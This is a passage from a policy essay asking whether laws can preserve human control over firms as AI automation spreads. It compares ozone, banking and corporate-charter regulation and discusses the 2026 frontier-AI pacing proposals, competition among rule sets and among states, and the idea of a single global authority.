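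The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, largely avoided this problem. Its members agreed to limit trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists can also detect violations without anyone's permission, because the chemicals end up in the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall again.

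Bank capital standards applied widely but relied on a weaker measure. In 1988 regulators from the leading industrial countries agreed in Basel that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Britain and the United States had already reached their own agreement, which put pressure on countries whose banks wanted to operate in London and New York. Banks raised their capital, but also moved loans off their books and bought assets that the rules treated as safer than they were. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its capital requirement shortly before its depositors queued to withdraw their money in September 2007.

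Regulation through American company charters is the clearest failure. In the late nineteenth century, New Jersey attracted many of the country's largest companies by letting them own shares in one another. It tightened its law in 1913, while Woodrow Wilson was governor. The stricter law failed to change how large companies worked, because they went to Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the new restrictions a few years later, but the companies didn't come back. About two thirds of the Fortune 500 now have Delaware charters. Legal scholars disagree about whether competition between states for charters harms investors, since a state can also attract companies by having good courts.

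Companies could escape New Jersey's law by registering elsewhere and still keep their New Jersey customers, because a company can do business in a state without being chartered there. A chemical producer that violated the Montreal Protocol risked losing its export markets. Rules therefore seem more effective when they apply wherever a firm sells, not just where it is registered.

The cost of complying also mattered. Ozone-damaging chemicals had relatively few producers, and substitutes became cheaper as companies invested in them. Human review may instead become more expensive relative to everything else as AI improves. It is also hard to observe, so a rule on human control resembles the bank standards more than the Montreal Protocol, and firms could satisfy it only on paper for years.

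### Laws that already require people to decide

The GDPR gives people a right not to face solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid the law by having an employee relay the score.

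Since January 2025, California has required that a doctor or another qualified health professional, not an insurer's software alone, make any decision that a patient's treatment is not medically necessary. But many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and state insurance law generally doesn't apply to their plans, which compete with insured ones. An employer's choice between the two depends on much more than who reviews claims.

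The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee and override them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this requirement.

Company law puts some limits on AI-run firms. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a human being, and a British company needs at least one human director. But a director can comply by approving whatever the firm's AI systems propose, as long as no court finds this negligent. The rules for American limited liability companies are looser. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that founders could set up one that software controls and no person owns. Wyoming has let algorithms manage some of these companies since 2021. Founders can choose where to register, so a strict state could lose companies to more permissive ones, as New Jersey did.

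### The pacing proposals of 2026

The main proposals of 2026 concerned the companies that build the most capable models rather than those that use them, such as hotels and insurers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the letter asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

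Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers have to slow down now and that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Sacks is right about any one company, but a company that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead.

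Later that month, six companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight but is voluntary. In the terms used above, F is close to zero apart from any damage to a company's reputation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

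At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a way to pace the most capable models. To limit how fast AI improves AI, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the plan, points out that the government could block a model's training as well as its release, which comes close to requiring a licence to train.

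To pace AI development, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Under such thresholds, a company could train a more capable model only once its safety and security measures were good enough. Selection would then favor companies that improve their safeguards, whereas a limit on computing power would slow every company without giving careful ones an advantage.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. According to the argument reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), audits and evaluators are fixed costs. If they came to $30 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.06% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 30%. Competition would then favour large companies even if the small ones were just as careful.

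Legislators could exempt small developers, but the rule would then not cover some of the regulated developers' competitors. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, particularly ones that anyone can download and modify. It would be better to base the duties on a model's capabilities than on its developer's size, though someone would still have to pay to test those capabilities.

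Other parts of the plan would burden the leading companies most. A wait of 60 to 90 days gives their competitors time to catch up, and a capability threshold applies to the most capable models first. These provisions are evidence against reading the whole plan as an attempt to protect Anthropic, but they don't remove suspicion about how the details get written. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects that big business originated these rules in the first place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that regulation can change what markets reward, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself and observes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

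Critics also think the proposals are too weak. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. Häggström (2026) considers this wait so short that it is almost meaningless, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but Parekh notes that they didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

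By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a bill would still need the president's signature. States could act sooner, and Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports his proposal that companies remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the new rules.

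These proposals could affect which accounting firms survive, even though none would require a firm to keep its partners in charge. Slower progress in AI would give established firms longer to adapt, so less of the change would happen through selection. It would also give legislators more time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worries that AI moves much faster than political institutions.

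### Competition among rules

Laws and internal rules can also spread or disappear according to how well their users do. Harré describes this for rules inside organizations:

ṙⱼ = rⱼ(Vⱼ − V̄)

Here rⱼ is the share of organizations that use rule set j, and ṙⱼ is how fast that share changes. Vⱼ is the rule set's fitness, which equals its benefits minus the cost of running it, and V̄ is average fitness across all organizations.

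Suppose human review adds 10 percentage points to a firm's annual growth but its cost takes away 8, for a fitness of 2. Working without review adds 5 and its cost takes away 1, for a fitness of 4. If 80% of firms have review, their share falls by about 0.3 percentage points in the first year, even though review brings larger benefits. If a liability law then adds 3 points to the cost of working without review, the fitness of those firms drops to 1 and the share with review starts to rise. The equation covers copying as well as growth, so we can't use it to tell whether the change is adaptation or selection.

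Harré favours having many overlapping authorities, because they can try different rules and because a company would find it harder to capture all of them. Each additional authority is another check if a firm must satisfy every authority where it has customers, but letting firms pick one gives the authorities a reason to compete by being lenient. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched to a different federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reason to please the firms it supervised because their fees funded it. Congress abolished the Office after the financial crisis.

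### Whether states face selection too

A government that restricts AI may worry about falling behind other countries in growth or military strength. Kulveit and colleagues expect this rivalry to push states to hand more of their own work, including defence and administration, to AI. They cite a 2024 study by MacInnes and co-authors, who write that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

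States rarely disappear now, so selection by elimination is weak. Differences in growth are a more realistic concern. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and a law that keeps people in charge makes one fall behind the other by 1% a year. After 25 years, its economy would be 22% smaller than the other's. If the gap were 5% a year, it would be 72% smaller. Many countries could accept the smaller loss, particularly if voters valued what the law gave them. Few governments facing a hostile neighbour would risk the larger one. Most would probably copy their rivals long before losing to them, which is adaptation under pressure, as with the hotel manager who automates out of fear.

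Governments could also come to depend on AI companies for tax revenue. Suppose a new rule would reduce these companies' tax payments by a tenth. If the companies provide 5% of a government's revenue, the government would lose 0.5% of its revenue. If they provide 60%, it would lose 6%, and a finance minister would find the rule much harder to support.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI to support people, but they also warn that redistribution can shift the problem from the economy to the state. Once citizens live on government payments, the state has economic leverage over them, so a tax could pay for everyone's groceries and still reduce their influence.

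### Agreement among states or a single authority

An international agreement could remove some of the pressure, since a country that restricts AI gives up little advantage if its rivals do the same. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. An agreement would depend on the two conditions that separated the Montreal Protocol from the bank standards: members must be able to detect violations, and countries that stay out must lose more than they gain. A limit on training very large models may meet both conditions, because training takes a lot of chips and electricity in a few places. A promise that people will make the important decisions in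 every firm would be much harder to check.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2004 that if competition were driving evolution toward a terrible outcome, only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could reliably control it. With no rivals, such an authority could accept slower growth indefinitely without having to persuade anyone. The lack of rivals is also dangerous, because citizens couldn't move to a better-run country and no other government could show that a different policy works. Whoever ran the authority would decide which organizations survive everywhere, so most people could lose their influence to the institution meant to protect it.

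The same concern applies on a smaller scale to an agency that can block training runs, because an official could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Legislators could also let companies appeal to a court, separate the people who test models from those who make the decisions, and make the agency's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Each safeguard slows the agency down, which is a drawback if models improve every few months.

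As first stated, premise 4 is false. Governments have repeatedly changed which organizations start and survive, and the Montreal Protocol shows that the effect can last for decades despite international competition. A narrower version is still plausible, in which governments can't preserve human control where review is expensive, hard to observe and easy to avoid by moving. Better tests of human reviewers and rules that apply wherever a firm sells would weaken that version too. But a regulator checking thousands of automated firms will probably need AI systems to do much of the work, and its officials may then approve decisions they haven't read.
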